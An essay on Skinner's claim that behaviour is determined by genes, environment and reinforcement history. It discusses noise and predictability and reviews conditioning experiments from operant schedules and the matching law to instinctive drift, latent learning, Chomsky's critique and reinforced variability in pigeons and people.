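# Is behaviour determined by environment and reinforcement history? Noise, prediction and agency in organisms and artificial systems

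## What Skinner claimed, and what determinism and noise mean

Behaviourism is a school of psychology that took shape in the early twentieth century. Behaviourists study what organisms do and how events around them change it, and many refuse to explain behaviour by thoughts, wishes or a will. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1904–1990), a behaviourist, held that an organism's genes, its present surroundings and the consequences of its past behaviour together determine what it does, in people as much as in rats.

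The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives the example of a hungry rat in a box with a lever and a lamp. Sooner or later the rat presses the lever while the lamp is lit, and food drops into a tray. From then on the rat presses more often when it is hungry and the lamp is lit. The food is a reinforcement, which is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. The pressing is operant behaviour, which is behaviour whose frequency depends on the consequences it has had. The rat's reinforcement history is the record of its past actions, the situations they occurred in and what followed them. A puff of air makes an eye blink by reflex, but nothing in the box makes the rat press the lever in that way. The food only changes how often the rat presses.

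An animal's whole reinforcement history matters because its present behaviour does not reveal it. Two animals may respond at the same rate today even though one has been fed after every response and the other only now and then. If the food stops, the second may go on responding far longer, which their current rates would not predict. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953, reissued 2014), Skinner reported that a pigeon with the right history of occasional food may respond as many as 10,000 times before it more or less stops.

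### The thesis

Skinner extended this scheme from the box to everything people do. Early in the 1953 book, he presents determinism as an assumption that scientists must make before starting work: "we must assume that behavior is lawful and determined". By the last chapter, he is using it to describe people. He places the causes of what a person does in a genetic process, the physical surroundings and the culture, and writes that "the environment determines the individual even when he alters the environment". He put the view most neatly in 1983, in a remark reprinted in a Macmillan textbook. Asked whether he thought of himself as he thought of the organisms he studied, he said yes, and that "so far as I know" his behaviour at any given moment was nothing more than the product of his genetic endowment, his personal history and the current setting.

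In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), Skinner used the same view to reject what he called "autonomous man", the inner person who supposedly starts actions without prior cause. "His existence depends upon our ignorance", he wrote, in a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2021) reprints. He argued that such inner causes give circular explanations. If our only evidence that a man is hungry is that he eats, then saying he eats because he is hungry describes one fact twice. Saying that a professor walks into the wrong classroom because his mind is absent explains no more. In each case, the speaker infers the inner cause from the behaviour, so the cause has exactly the properties that the behaviour requires.

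The argument works much better against some inner causes than against others. Skinner described a chain in which an animal goes without water, becomes thirsty and drinks. The thirst explains nothing if an observer infers it from the drinking, and it adds nothing to the history if the observer infers it from the lack of water. Skinner conceded that an independent measurement of thirst would predict the drinking without any history, and would even be preferable, since the thirst exists now and the deprivation is in the past. In 1953 he thought such measurements were seldom available. Neuroscientists can now record and activate the neurons involved in thirst in mice.

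He also argued that even if the middle link is real, the first and third must be lawfully related unless there is "a weak spot in our causal chain", so a scientist can relate the deprivation directly to the drinking. That exception matters because if chance enters while experience is changing the body, or while the body is producing the act, two animals with the same history can do different things. Even with full knowledge of their histories, an observer could not predict which animal will do what.

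Skinner accepted that genes influence behaviour, though critics have often charged that he denied it. In 1953 he cited the gross differences in behaviour between species as proof that genetic constitution matters. He gave genes little space because nobody could alter them after conception, which made them useless to a psychologist who wanted to change behaviour. David Palmer collected further evidence in a 2012 foreword to Skinner's *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969). In *Walden Two*, Skinner's novel about a planned community, the ten-year-olds have shared one environment since birth, yet their IQs vary almost as widely as those of the general population. In 1966 Skinner published an article on how evolution and individual experience each contribute to behaviour. Even Noam Chomsky, in a hostile 1971 essay on chomsky.info, included "genetic endowment" when he summed up the thesis he was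 attacking. Palmer attributes the misreading partly to Skinner's experiments, in which he very quickly trained rats and pigeons to do arbitrary things, because they made it look as if training could do anything.

Skinner also did not deny that things happen inside the organism. He wrote in 1971 that shifting control to the environment does "not leave an empty organism" (B. F. Skinner Foundation collection, 2022), and he expected physiology to tell us more about what goes on inside the skin. He objected to explanations that stop at inner events. Other behaviourists found even this position too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Edward Tolman, Clark Hull and Edwin Guthrie among those who disagreed with much of what he wrote about inner causes.

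### A finding, an assumption, or neither

Skinner described determinism in two ways that are hard to combine. In one essay he called it a "fundamental postulate" without which there could be no science of psychology (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 23*). In 1971 he made it sound more like a finding that builds up over time, writing that our exemption from complete determinism "is revoked as a scientific analysis progresses" (reprinted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2021). If psychologists have to assume determinism to do any experiment, their experiments cannot test it. If the support is instead the growing list of behaviours they have explained, that list shows that consequences matter a great deal, but it is not evidence about the variation left unexplained.

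His successors have not settled the matter. A post on the website of the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI) calls a firm commitment to environmental determinism probably the most essential ingredient in behaviourism's successes. Its case is largely practical. Behaviourists who refused to regard any behaviour as unchangeable went on to develop treatments for autism, which others had thought untreatable. But the post moves from claiming that behaviour can change with circumstances to claiming that under most conditions it must, and that it occurs only as a function of the environment. Successful treatment supports the first claim but not the second. The post also contrasts this commitment with explanations by fixed inherited traits, so those who read Skinner as a pure environmentalist can find some encouragement within the field.

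According to the same post, not every behaviourist follows Skinner on free will. Behaviourists also disagree about determinism itself. Tarui, Conrado and colleagues (2022) report that the specialist literature suggests most radical behaviourists (those who follow Skinner's version of behaviourism) regard their philosophy as deterministic, while some argue that an indeterministic position is more coherent and more useful. They caution that this literature may not represent the wider community of behaviour analysts, whose views they set out to study. A teaching text from St. Cloud State University uses a milder definition, in which determinism means only that behaviour is lawful, and teaches that a determined behaviour is one that somebody can change.

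There is a good case that behaviour analysis does not need determinism. Baum (1995), in *Radical Behaviorism and the Concept of Agency*, made the denial of agency the central tenet of radical behaviourism, on the grounds that behaviour consists of ordinary natural events. Radioactive decay is also an ordinary natural event, and on the usual view of physics nothing determines when a particular atom decays. Baum's tenet could therefore still hold if some behaviour turned out to be partly random. Skinner's laboratory practice could also continue unchanged, because he measured the probability of a response, and a law about probabilities may be exact without determining the next response. He thought it a great advantage to study variables that merely make a response more probable.

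### Determinism, causation and predictability

Determinism, in the strict sense, is the thesis that the complete state of a system at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. The complete state of a rat includes every ion in its brain, and if anything outside the rat can disturb it, the system has to include that too. Skinner lists only genes, history and setting. Determinism can therefore be true even if those three factors don't fully determine behaviour. Suppose two rats have the same genes, history and box, but behave differently because the random jostling of molecules wired their brains slightly differently as they grew. Every one of those molecules may still have obeyed deterministic laws.

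Causation is a looser relation. Skinner wanted to replace the word "cause" with "a change in an independent variable", meaning only that certain events tend to occur together in a certain order. His own discussion shows why that is too weak. If fat people tend to be jolly, he observed, the fatness may cause the jollity, or the jollity the fatness. We tell the two apart by intervening. One thing causes another, in the sense that experimenters need, when changing the first while everything else stays the same would change the second or its probability.

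Finally, predictability is how well an observer with given information and computing power can forecast what a system does, so it depends on the observer as well as the system. A trainer who knows an animal's history may be able to predict behaviour that a visitor cannot.

People often run these together, and a few cases pull them apart:

- Put a speck of radium beside a Geiger counter and the clicks speed up; take it away and they slow down. The radium causes the clicks, yet on the usual reading of quantum mechanics nothing determines the moment of the next one.
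- A pseudo-random generator is a deterministic program whose output looks random and repeats exactly when it starts from the same number, the seed. An observer without the seed may do no better than guess. Here there is determinism with almost no predictability.
- Nobody can forecast when one radium atom will decay, but anyone can forecast very accurately what fraction of a gram will be left after a century. Large numbers make chance events predictable in bulk.
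- A falling barometer predicts a storm and does not cause it.
- In Newton's mechanics the complete state of the planets at noon fixes where they were that morning just as firmly as where they will be at night. Noon did not cause the morning, so determination and causation differ as well.

Skinner used some of these distinctions himself. The physicist Oliver Lodge had argued that no scientist could calculate the path of a common fly, and that the fly must therefore have some power of self-determination. Skinner replied that difficulty in calculating the path does not prove capriciousness, "though it may make it impossible to prove anything else". He was right, but an uncalculated path is not evidence for determinism either. He also considered a man who hears a forecast that he will buy a certain car and buys another one to spite the forecaster. Keeping the forecast from him avoids this problem.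 Telling him the forecast influences his choice but does not make it any less determined.

Whether an act is the agent's own is a further question, and no answer to the other three settles it without more argument.

### What goes under the name of noise

A trained rat put in the same box on two mornings will not press the lever at exactly the same moments. Researchers call such variation noise. Here the word means any variation in behaviour that remains when an experimenter holds the causes under study fixed. What counts as noise therefore depends on the experiment, and one researcher's noise may be what another researcher studies. Noise can come from three sources.

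Much of the noise in behaviour comes from causes that nobody measured. Skinner's example is a person in a room with a glass of water. The experimenter knows how long the person has gone without drinking, how warm the room is and how salty lunch was. The person may still not drink, because he suspects a practical joke, grew up where people drink only in private, or wants to prove the experimenter wrong. Skinner treated these as further variables to study. That is the right response to this kind of noise, since each new measurement removes some of it.

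A second source is chaos, a kind of deterministic change in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Two runs of a weather model that start almost identically soon forecast different storms. More measurement helps much less here, because each extra decimal place in the starting state extends the useful forecast only a little. Skinner cited the weather as a subject that had once looked hopeless and had lately become lawful. Weather is lawful, but a forecast for a particular afternoon next month is still of little use. If nervous systems contain chaotic processes, some behaviour could also be lawful but hard to predict far ahead.

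The last source is irreducible chance, which means that two systems in exactly the same complete state, under the same laws, can go on to do different things. No measurement could remove this, because there is nothing further to measure. Skinner discussed the possibility in terms of the uncertainty principle in quantum physics, which he described as a limit on the information a physicist can possess. On the more common reading, the missing information does not exist, although some physicists defend deterministic versions of the theory. Skinner allowed that many human acts might involve such processes, but answered that this would not make them free, only perhaps "beyond the range of a predictive or controlling science". He was right about freedom, but he seems not to have noticed that if irreducible chance does reach behaviour, then behaviour is not "completely determined", and the fundamental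 postulate is false as stated, even if every law of reinforcement holds.

The sources can also combine. A chance event in one molecule may be far too small to matter until a chaotic process enlarges it.

An experimenter cannot usually see which source is producing the variation, but can rule out some possibilities by fixing more of the possible causes and measuring what still varies. For example, if the rats in a colony press anywhere from 100 to 900 times an hour, giving them all the same training might shrink the range to between 300 and 600, and using genetically identical rats might shrink it again. Each reduction shows that the newly fixed causes had been producing some of the spread. The remaining spread sets an upper limit on the contribution of chance, because it also includes the effects of every cause that still differs between animals. If it does not shrink as more causes are fixed,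 that counts against Skinner's short list of causes, provided the items on the list really were the same for each animal. It does not refute determinism, which allows for causes that no one has listed. If no spread remained, that would show only that the fixed causes are enough to produce the behaviour at the precision of the recording.

Skinner recommended studying animals rather than people partly because animals allow such control. An experimenter can arrange their genetic histories and their lives, for instance by raising an animal in darkness to study how it learns to see. Skinner mostly used that control to show that a condition has an effect, by changing the condition and observing the resulting change in behaviour. To find out whether his list is complete, the experimenter has to hold the conditions constant and check whether the behaviour stays constant too. The consequences of what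 an animal does are the natural place to begin, because they are the cause he could manipulate best.

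## Conditioning experiments: how far consequences control behaviour

Skinner studied consequences with the operant chamber, a closed box in which an animal can repeat one simple act while a machine delivers food according to a rule. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957) describes the version for pigeons. The bird pecks at a translucent plastic disc, the key, and each peck closes an electrical circuit. When the rule's conditions are met, a tray of grain comes within reach for about four seconds. A pen steps across a moving strip of paper at every peck, so fast pecking draws a steep line and a pause draws a flat one. Skinner used the frequency of an act as a practical measure of its probability, so he wanted an act that was easy to record and that an animal could repeat many times without tiring.

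The rule that decides which pecks produce food is a schedule of reinforcement. Skinner described four basic ones:

- On a fixed-interval schedule, food follows the first peck after a set time, say ten minutes since the last food. The pigeon hardly pecks at first and then speeds up until the food comes, which draws a row of scallops on the paper.
- On a variable-interval schedule, the waiting time varies around an average. The pigeon pecks at a nearly constant rate.
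- A fixed-ratio schedule works like piecework pay, with food after a set number of pecks. The pigeon pecks fast and pauses mostly just after eating. Some birds worked for food that came only once in 900 pecks.
- On a variable-ratio schedule, the number varies around an average, as on a slot machine. Animals respond very fast, and can go on even when the food does not repay the energy they spend.

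Interval and ratio schedules produce different rates of pecking because of what the bird is doing when food arrives. On an interval schedule, food becomes more likely the longer the bird waits, so food tends to follow a peck that comes after a pause. On a ratio schedule, waiting gains nothing, and food usually arrives in the middle of a quick run. The interval schedule therefore strengthens slower pecking than the ratio schedule does. Skinner and his colleague Charles Ferster tested this explanation by giving a bird on a variable-interval schedule food only for pecks that followed a pause of about three seconds. Its rate dropped immediately. When they gave food only for pecks within rapid bursts, the rate rose.

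This is good evidence of causation, and the control could be very precise. Ferster and Skinner got nine different performances from one animal by pairing each of nine patterns on the key with a different schedule. The effects also continued after the food stopped. After long exposure to the 900-peck schedule, a pigeon pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours without food, or between four and five times a second.

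But the schedule alone does not determine the reinforcement history, because the animal's own behaviour helps to produce it. In one experiment a peck produced food only if the pigeon had not pecked for three minutes, and any earlier peck restarted the clock. A bird that gets slightly too little food grows hungrier and pecks more, so it restarts the clock more often and gets even less, while a bird that gets slightly too much pecks less and earns more. The American Scientist article calls the arrangement inherently unstable, and in one session of 143 hours the food eventually came so often that the pigeon was rapidly gaining weight. Two birds that start with nearly the same hunger could therefore end up with very different histories under the same rule.

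### The matching law

Outside the chamber, an animal always has more than one thing it could do. Herrnstein (1961) studied how consequences divide behaviour between alternatives in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response*. He gave three pigeons a red key on the left and a white key on the right, both available at once and each with its own variable-interval schedule. He set the schedules so that the two keys together offered food every 1.5 minutes on average, and changed only how the food was split between them. The pairs of average intervals were 3 and 3 minutes, 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, 1.8 and 9 minutes, and 1.5 minutes on one key with no food on the other. The birds spent between 16 and 45 sessions on each pair, and each session ended after 60 deliveries of food.

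Interval schedules suit this question because a pigeon that pecks quickly and visits both keys will collect nearly all the food on offer, however it divides its pecks. The pigeon can therefore change that division while the split of food between the keys stays close to what the experimenter set.

Herrnstein found that each bird's share of pecks on a key came close to the share of food it got there, with a largest discrepancy of about 8%. If B1 and B2 are the rates of pecking on the two keys, and R1 and R2 the rates of reinforcement, then

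B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2).

Under the matching law, a pigeon's share of pecks on each key equals that key's share of the food. Herrnstein derived the law from a simpler rule, in which the rate of pecking on each key is proportional to the rate of food on that key. If B1 and B2 are the pecking rates and R1 and R2 are the food rates, then B1 = kR1 and B2 = kR2, with the same constant k. The first key's share of pecks is kR1/(kR1 + kR2), which reduces to R1/(R1 + R2) because k cancels. On this account, the pigeon matches without comparing the keys.

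Herrnstein himself pointed out that, contrary to the simple rule, doubling the food does not double the responding when an animal has only one key or lever. He later replaced the straight line with a curve, B1 = kR1/(R1 + R2 + Re), where Re is the reinforcement the animal gets from everything else it does in the box, and k is now the highest response rate it can reach. The expression for B2 has the same denominator, so the denominators cancel and matching still follows. With one key, the equation becomes B = kR/(R + Re), which levels off as food becomes plentiful.

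The close fit also depended on a detail of the procedure. For 1.5 seconds after a pigeon changed keys, no peck could produce food. Without this delay, two of the birds received about 66% of their food on one key but gave it only 50% and 56% of their pecks. Herrnstein proposed that food arriving immediately after a switch reinforced switching itself, making it a third operant that brought the two keys' shares of pecks closer together. This explanation still relies on consequences, so it doesn't count against Skinner's view. But it does mean that the equation describes pigeons under a procedure Herrnstein designed to remove a competing source of reinforcement.

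Researchers now mostly use a more flexible version, the generalised matching law, which William Baum proposed in 1974:

log(B1/B2) = a log(R1/R2) + log b.

The sensitivity a measures how strongly the ratio of responses follows the ratio of reinforcers. The bias b represents any constant preference for one side, such as a key that is easier to peck. When a and b both equal 1, the equation reduces to strict matching. When a is below 1, the animal spreads its responses more evenly than the reinforcers are spread, which researchers call undermatching.

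If one key yields 40 reinforcers an hour and the other 20, strict matching predicts that 40/60, or 66.7%, of the pecks will go to the richer key. If sensitivity (a) is 0.8 and there is no bias (b = 1), the ratio of pecks is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74 to 1, so the richer key gets 1.74/2.74, or 63.5%.

A sensitivity of 0.8 is typical of animals in such experiments, according to *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (2026), and the fitted line usually accounts for at least 90% of the variation in response ratios. *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* describes reports of approximate matching in species from fruit flies to humans. Few generalisations in psychology cover so many species, but matching is less impressive as a prediction about an individual, because researchers usually fit a and b to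 each animal after seeing its choices. Unless they can explain in advance why a is 0.9 for one animal and 0.6 for another, that difference is still noise in the sense used here.

The fit can also be much worse. *Inferring reward prediction errors in patients with schizophrenia* reports a sensitivity of only 0.37 for the comparison group without the illness when choosing between two decks of cards. In the example above, that sensitivity would put 56.4% of choices on the richer side. The fit was worse still for the rats in *Large-N Rat Data Enables Phenotyping of Risky Decision-Making* (2022), which did a gambling task. Some uninjured animals followed the rewards closely while others were indifferent or preferred the riskier option, and the law accounted for only 39% of the variation across the group. The options in this task differ in risk as well as in reward rate, which makes it a harder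 test than Herrnstein's but also closer to the choices that animals face outside the laboratory.

Undermatching can have several causes. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* (2021), a study of mice and monkeys, lists failing to notice which option is better, crediting the wrong action, and choosing too randomly. The law cannot distinguish between these causes. For example, if food is split two to one, a pigeon that matches perfectly on 81% of its pecks and chooses a key by coin toss on the rest will send about 63.5% of its pecks to the richer key. A pigeon that never chooses by coin toss but has a sensitivity of 0.8 will send the same share.

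The matching law also does not predict individual pecks. A pigeon that repeats left, left, right all day gives the left key two thirds of its pecks, and an observer who knows the pattern can predict every one. Another pigeon might peck left with a probability of two thirds each time, regardless of its earlier pecks. An observer could do no better than always guess "left" and be wrong a third of the time. If the left key yields two thirds of the food, both birds match perfectly. The matching law could therefore be exactly true whether or not determinism is true. To predict single choices, researchers need at least the order in which rewards came, which the totals leave out.

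### Animals that stopped doing what they were paid for

In Herrnstein's experiment the birds had little to do except peck. Keller and Marian Breland, two former students of Skinner's, used his methods outside the laboratory to train animals for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success, and they described the failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961).

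One was a raccoon that had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box for food. It easily learned to pick up a single coin, though it was slow to let go. When the Brelands required two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. This behaviour got worse over time, even though it earned no food. Pig after pig developed a similar problem. A pig would at first carry large wooden coins quickly to a "piggy bank", usually four or five for each reward. After some weeks or months it began to drop each coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not earn enough food in a day. Making the pig hungrier made the problem worse.

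The Brelands called this instinctive drift. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, and pigs root for food. In both cases the species' feeding behaviour replaced the trained act, even though it took more effort and delayed the food. The Brelands concluded that conditioning theory had wrongly assumed that an animal enters the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that any response can be attached to any stimulus about equally well.

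It is unclear how common such drift is. The Brelands picked their examples from a large number of failures, did not say how many animals of each species had drifted, and had no comparison groups. Where they did give proportions, individuals with similar training differed. They wanted one set of chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half developed a strong habit of scratching at the floor, and about another quarter did something else, such as pecking at spots. In another display, chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide. About 20% failed because they dragged capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor, while the others went on earning their food. The Brelands did not explain why only some chickens did this.

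Instinctive drift counts against the claim that consequences alone control behaviour, but much less against Skinner's full thesis, which included genes. The pig's history may also have contributed to the drift. In the learning Ivan Pavlov studied, an object that regularly comes before food begins to trigger feeding movements, whether or not those movements produce food. A coin that has preceded hundreds of meals is such an object, which could explain why the drift took weeks to appear and why hunger made it worse. If so, an observer who knew the pig's species and whole history could have expected the drift, while one who knew only which acts had produced food would have predicted the opposite.

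*Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) made it harder to dismiss the Brelands' raccoons and pigs as oddities, because it used laboratory rats. The rats drank saccharin-flavoured water from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. Afterwards, some rats received a shock to the feet, and others became ill from radiation or an injection of lithium. After several rounds, the experimenters tested the flavour separately from the light and noise. The shocked rats avoided water that came with the light and noise much more than they avoided the flavour, while the rats that had been ill did the opposite.

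This crossover is evidence against two simpler explanations. If the flavour had been easier to notice, both groups should have avoided it more than the other cue. If illness had been a stronger punishment than shock, the ill rats should have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, and that he and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with food pellets. Rats learned to avoid pellets of a particular size after shock and pellets of a particular taste after illness.

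In *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, Domjan (2015) explains that the original experiment had no control groups, so the rats may not have connected cue and consequence at all. Illness might make a rat wary of tastes in general, and shock might make it wary of lights and noises. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but soon fade. The effect of illness on taste was present 35 minutes after a lithium injection and gone after six hours.

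Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment in which such wariness could not produce the result. Each rat had one trial, in which its licks produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and either shock or illness followed. The next day, every rat that had been shocked was made ill, and every rat that had been ill was shocked, so all had experienced both. Several days later, the rats almost completely refused the light if shock had followed it and the saccharin if illness had followed it. They showed no sign of having learned the other two pairings.

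These rats' refusal was nearly total, and anyone who knew the pairing could have predicted it. But predicting it also requires knowing which cues rats readily connect with which consequences, and no record of an individual rat's experiences contains that fact. An experimenter who ignored this inherited tendency would have failed to control the behaviour, for example when trying to teach a rat to avoid a light by making it ill.

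### Learning a maze without food

The Brelands and Garcia found limits on what reinforcement could teach. Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik had reported in 1930 that rats could learn something useful without a food reward. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of fourteen T-shaped units once a day. The first group found food at the end every day, the second never did, and the third did only from day 11 onwards.

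On day 12, after finding food only once, the third group did as well as the rats that had found it every day, according to the caption to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. If each reward strengthens the turns that led to it, the third group should have started to improve slowly that day, as the first group had at the beginning. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the unrewarded runs and used it once they had a reason to.

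The result is usually taken to show that learning and performance are different. By day 10 the second and third groups had the same kind of history and behaved in much the same way, so slow running did not show that either group had learned little. This is a problem for anyone who counts only rewards, but less of a problem for the idea that history determines behaviour. Reinforcement history, as defined here, includes actions that earned nothing, so it includes the rats' ten days of wandering.

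The unrewarded rats may have had some reinforcement during those ten days. Ormrod (2008) notes that they also improved somewhat, which suggests that something at the end of the maze, perhaps the chance to get out, may have been worth reaching. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and counted it as an error to say that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. That seems right. But if behaviourists answer every such experiment by supposing a hidden reinforcer, their theory cannot be tested. To test it, an experimenter has to specify the supposed reinforcer and remove it, for instance by keeping the rats in the maze after they reach the end.

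### Chomsky's objection and MacCorquodale's reply

The same difficulty is much worse with human speech, where nobody controls the speaker's reinforcement history. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain what people say with the concepts he had developed for rats and pigeons. Chomsky (1959) argued in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* that those concepts lose their meaning when applied to speech. He wrote that words such as "stimulus" and "reinforcer", which refer to a particular light and a pellet of food in the chamber, "may be mere homonyms" when used outside it.

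Chomsky's best-known example is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting control the response. But the person might have said that it clashes with the wallpaper, that it is hanging too low, or that it recalls a camping trip. In each case Skinner could name another property as the stimulus, but Chomsky objected that "we identify the stimulus when we hear the response."

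Chomsky made the same charge against reinforcement. Skinner had written of people who are reinforced by hearing the music they play or by the thought of readers centuries later, even though a future reader cannot affect a living writer. Chomsky argued that calling something reinforcing in this loose sense only means that the person likes or wants it. The explanation is then as circular as the explanations by inner causes that Skinner rejected.

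Part of the problem is that a reinforcer is defined as something that makes behaviour more frequent, so the claim that reinforcers do this cannot be false. In 1950, the psychologist Paul Meehl proposed a way to make claims about reinforcement testable. An experimenter first shows that food strengthens one response, such as pressing a lever, and then predicts that it will strengthen others, such as pulling a chain. Such predictions sometimes fail, as they did with the Brelands' pigs and Garcia's rats, which is a reason to think that the term "reinforcement" has real content in the laboratory.

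Kenneth MacCorquodale, a behaviourist, answered in 1970 with *On Chomsky's Review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*. He complained that Chomsky had blamed Skinner for other behaviourists' theories, such as the idea that reinforcement works by reducing a drive like hunger. He described Skinner's book as a hypothesis that the principles found in animals also govern speech, and said that Chomsky had produced no evidence against it. The painting is only one of the things that affect what a person says, along with the listener and whatever somebody has just asked, so on Skinner's account we should expect different remarks about the same picture.

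The point about the painting is a good one. If a teacher asks which school the painter belonged to, "Dutch" becomes far more likely, and an experimenter could test this by changing the question and keeping the picture. But MacCorquodale claims less than Skinner did. Skinner had written that the basic processes behind verbal behaviour were "now fairly well understood" and that the methods extended to people "without serious modification", and an untested hypothesis does not justify that confidence. No remark could count against the hypothesis if the list of possible influences is endless and nobody writes it down before the person speaks.

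Chomsky accepted that anyone who studies the causes of behaviour will try to describe a response as a function of the organism's past inputs, and called this merely the definition of the problem. He disagreed with Skinner about how complicated that function is and how much the speaker's inborn structure contributes to it. On Chomsky's view, even if behaviour were fully determined, the history of reinforcement would still be a poor guide to what a person will say next.

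His objection therefore succeeds against explanations that name the reinforcer only after the behaviour has occurred, including much of *Verbal Behavior*. It does not apply to experiments, with people or pigeons, in which the experimenter names the consequence in advance, delivers it, withholds it and counts how often the behaviour occurs. A therapist who predicts that praise will make a child speak more often can test this by stopping the praise for a week and checking whether the child speaks less.

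## Experiments that reward animals and people for being unpredictable

In most of the experiments described so far, food made behaviour more regular. An experimenter can also reward irregularity, by giving an animal more food when it does something it has not done lately. If this works, an animal's reinforcement history can make it harder to predict.

Unpredictability is often useful in the wild. A hare running from a fox is harder to catch if it mixes left turns, right turns and straight runs. Neuringer and Jensen (2012), in *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant*, also describe laboratory rats that ran about frantically when someone jangled keys. In 1957 a researcher noticed that rats hid instead if there was a small box in the cage, which suggested that the frantic running was a way of escaping predators. Such behaviour is typical of a species and needs no training.

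In 1966, Donald Blough tested whether pigeons could learn to be unpredictable. He sorted the pauses between pecks into 16 ranges, narrow for short pauses and wide for long ones, so that a bird pecking at random moments, like the clicks of a Geiger counter, would use all 16 equally often. He gave a bird food if its latest pause fell in the range it had used least often over its last 150 pecks. The birds came close to random pecking, but they made too many pauses of under half a second for it to be fully random, and their long pauses tended to follow other long pauses.

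### The lag procedure

Most later experiments have used sequences of choices instead of pauses. Suppose that a pigeon pecks four times per trial, each time on either a left key (L) or a right key (R). On a lag 3 schedule, the sequence LLRL earns food only if the pigeon did not produce LLRL on any of the last three trials. If it did, the chamber briefly goes dark instead. On a lag *n* schedule, the sequence has to differ from each of the last *n*.

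In 1982, Barry Schwartz rewarded pigeons for making a different sequence of pecks from the one before, but each sequence also had to contain exactly four left and four right pecks. The birds seldom earned food, and Schwartz concluded that reinforcement could not produce variability. Page and Neuringer (1985) suspected that the second requirement was responsible for the poor results. Only 70 of the 256 possible sequences of eight pecks have four on each key, so a bird that pecked at random would fail on nearly three quarters of its trials.

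Page and Neuringer dropped this requirement, and their pigeons earned food far more often. In one experiment, the percentage of different sequences rose as the lag was raised in steps from 5 to 25, then fell slightly at 50. At lag 50, the comparison carried over from one day to the next, so the first sequence of a session had to differ from the last 50 of the session before. If a bird chose each peck by tossing a fair coin, the chance that a sequence differed from all of the last 50 would be (255/256)^50, or about 82%. *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* (Neuringer, 2004) reports that the pigeons came to approximate such a random model.

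The birds might have varied only because they did not get food on every trial, since irregular food is known to make behaviour more variable. Page and Neuringer therefore added a yoked control, in which the pigeons still made eight pecks per trial and got food as often as under lag 50, regardless of which sequence they made. Their behaviour became much less varied, and easy sequences such as LLLLLLLL and RRRRRRRR tended to dominate. The variation under lag 50 therefore depended on the rule linking food to the birds' pecks, not just on how often they got food.

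In a 1989 study by Armando Machado, pigeons varied their behaviour about as much as the reinforcement schedule required, and how often they were fed for it made almost no difference. Other researchers rewarded porpoises for jumps and turns that the trainers had not seen before, and the animals began doing things that nobody had seen any porpoise do.

### The U value and its flaw

To say how variable a pigeon is, researchers usually calculate its U value (U stands for uncertainty). This is the entropy of the animal's choices divided by the largest entropy they could have. Entropy, in this sense, measures how uncertain an observer would be about a choice if the observer knew only how often the animal makes each one. If there are N possible sequences, and the animal produces sequence i on a proportion p_i of trials, then

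U = −Σ p_i log p_i / log N.

A sequence that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. If there are four possible sequences, an animal that always makes the same one scores 0. An animal that makes only two of them, equally often, scores log 2/log 4, or 0.5, and one that makes all four equally often scores 1.

Like the matching law, the formula uses only proportions and ignores the order of the choices. An animal that keeps repeating A, B, C, D makes each choice on a quarter of trials and scores the maximum of 1, even though its choices are easy to predict. *An Analysis of U-Value as a Measure of Variability* shows this with simulated data. A hundred choices in a repeating cycle scored 1.0, and so did 25 of the first choice followed by 25 of each of the others. A hundred random choices scored slightly lower, at 0.98, because random choices are rarely spread perfectly evenly.

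Page and Neuringer were aware of the problem and also calculated U for pairs and triplets of pecks. Calculating U for pairs would detect the repetition in the example, because the animal produces only AB, BC, CD and DA out of 16 possible pairs, which gives a U value of log 4/log 16, or 0.5. But a longer repeating cycle could contain every pair equally often and so have a U value of 1 for pairs. A high U value therefore shows that an animal uses its options evenly, but researchers also need to test the order of its responses before calling it unpredictable.

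### Training students to pass tests of randomness

Neuringer (1986), in *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, used a larger set of tests on people. For decades, psychologists had asked people to call out heads and tails in a random order, like the tosses of a fair coin, and had found patterns in the answers. Many concluded that people are incapable of random behaviour. Neuringer thought people might only lack practice, just as someone who has heard violin music only on the radio cannot play a concerto when asked but might learn to.

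In Neuringer's first experiment, seven undergraduates pressed the keys 1 and 2 as randomly as they could, 6,000 times each. Every student's sequence differed from the output of a computer's random number generator on at least two of five statistical tests. Neuringer then showed the students how they were doing on the tests after every set of 100 presses. After 166 to 483 of these sets, each student had produced 60 consecutive sets that did not differ from the computer's on any of the five tests.

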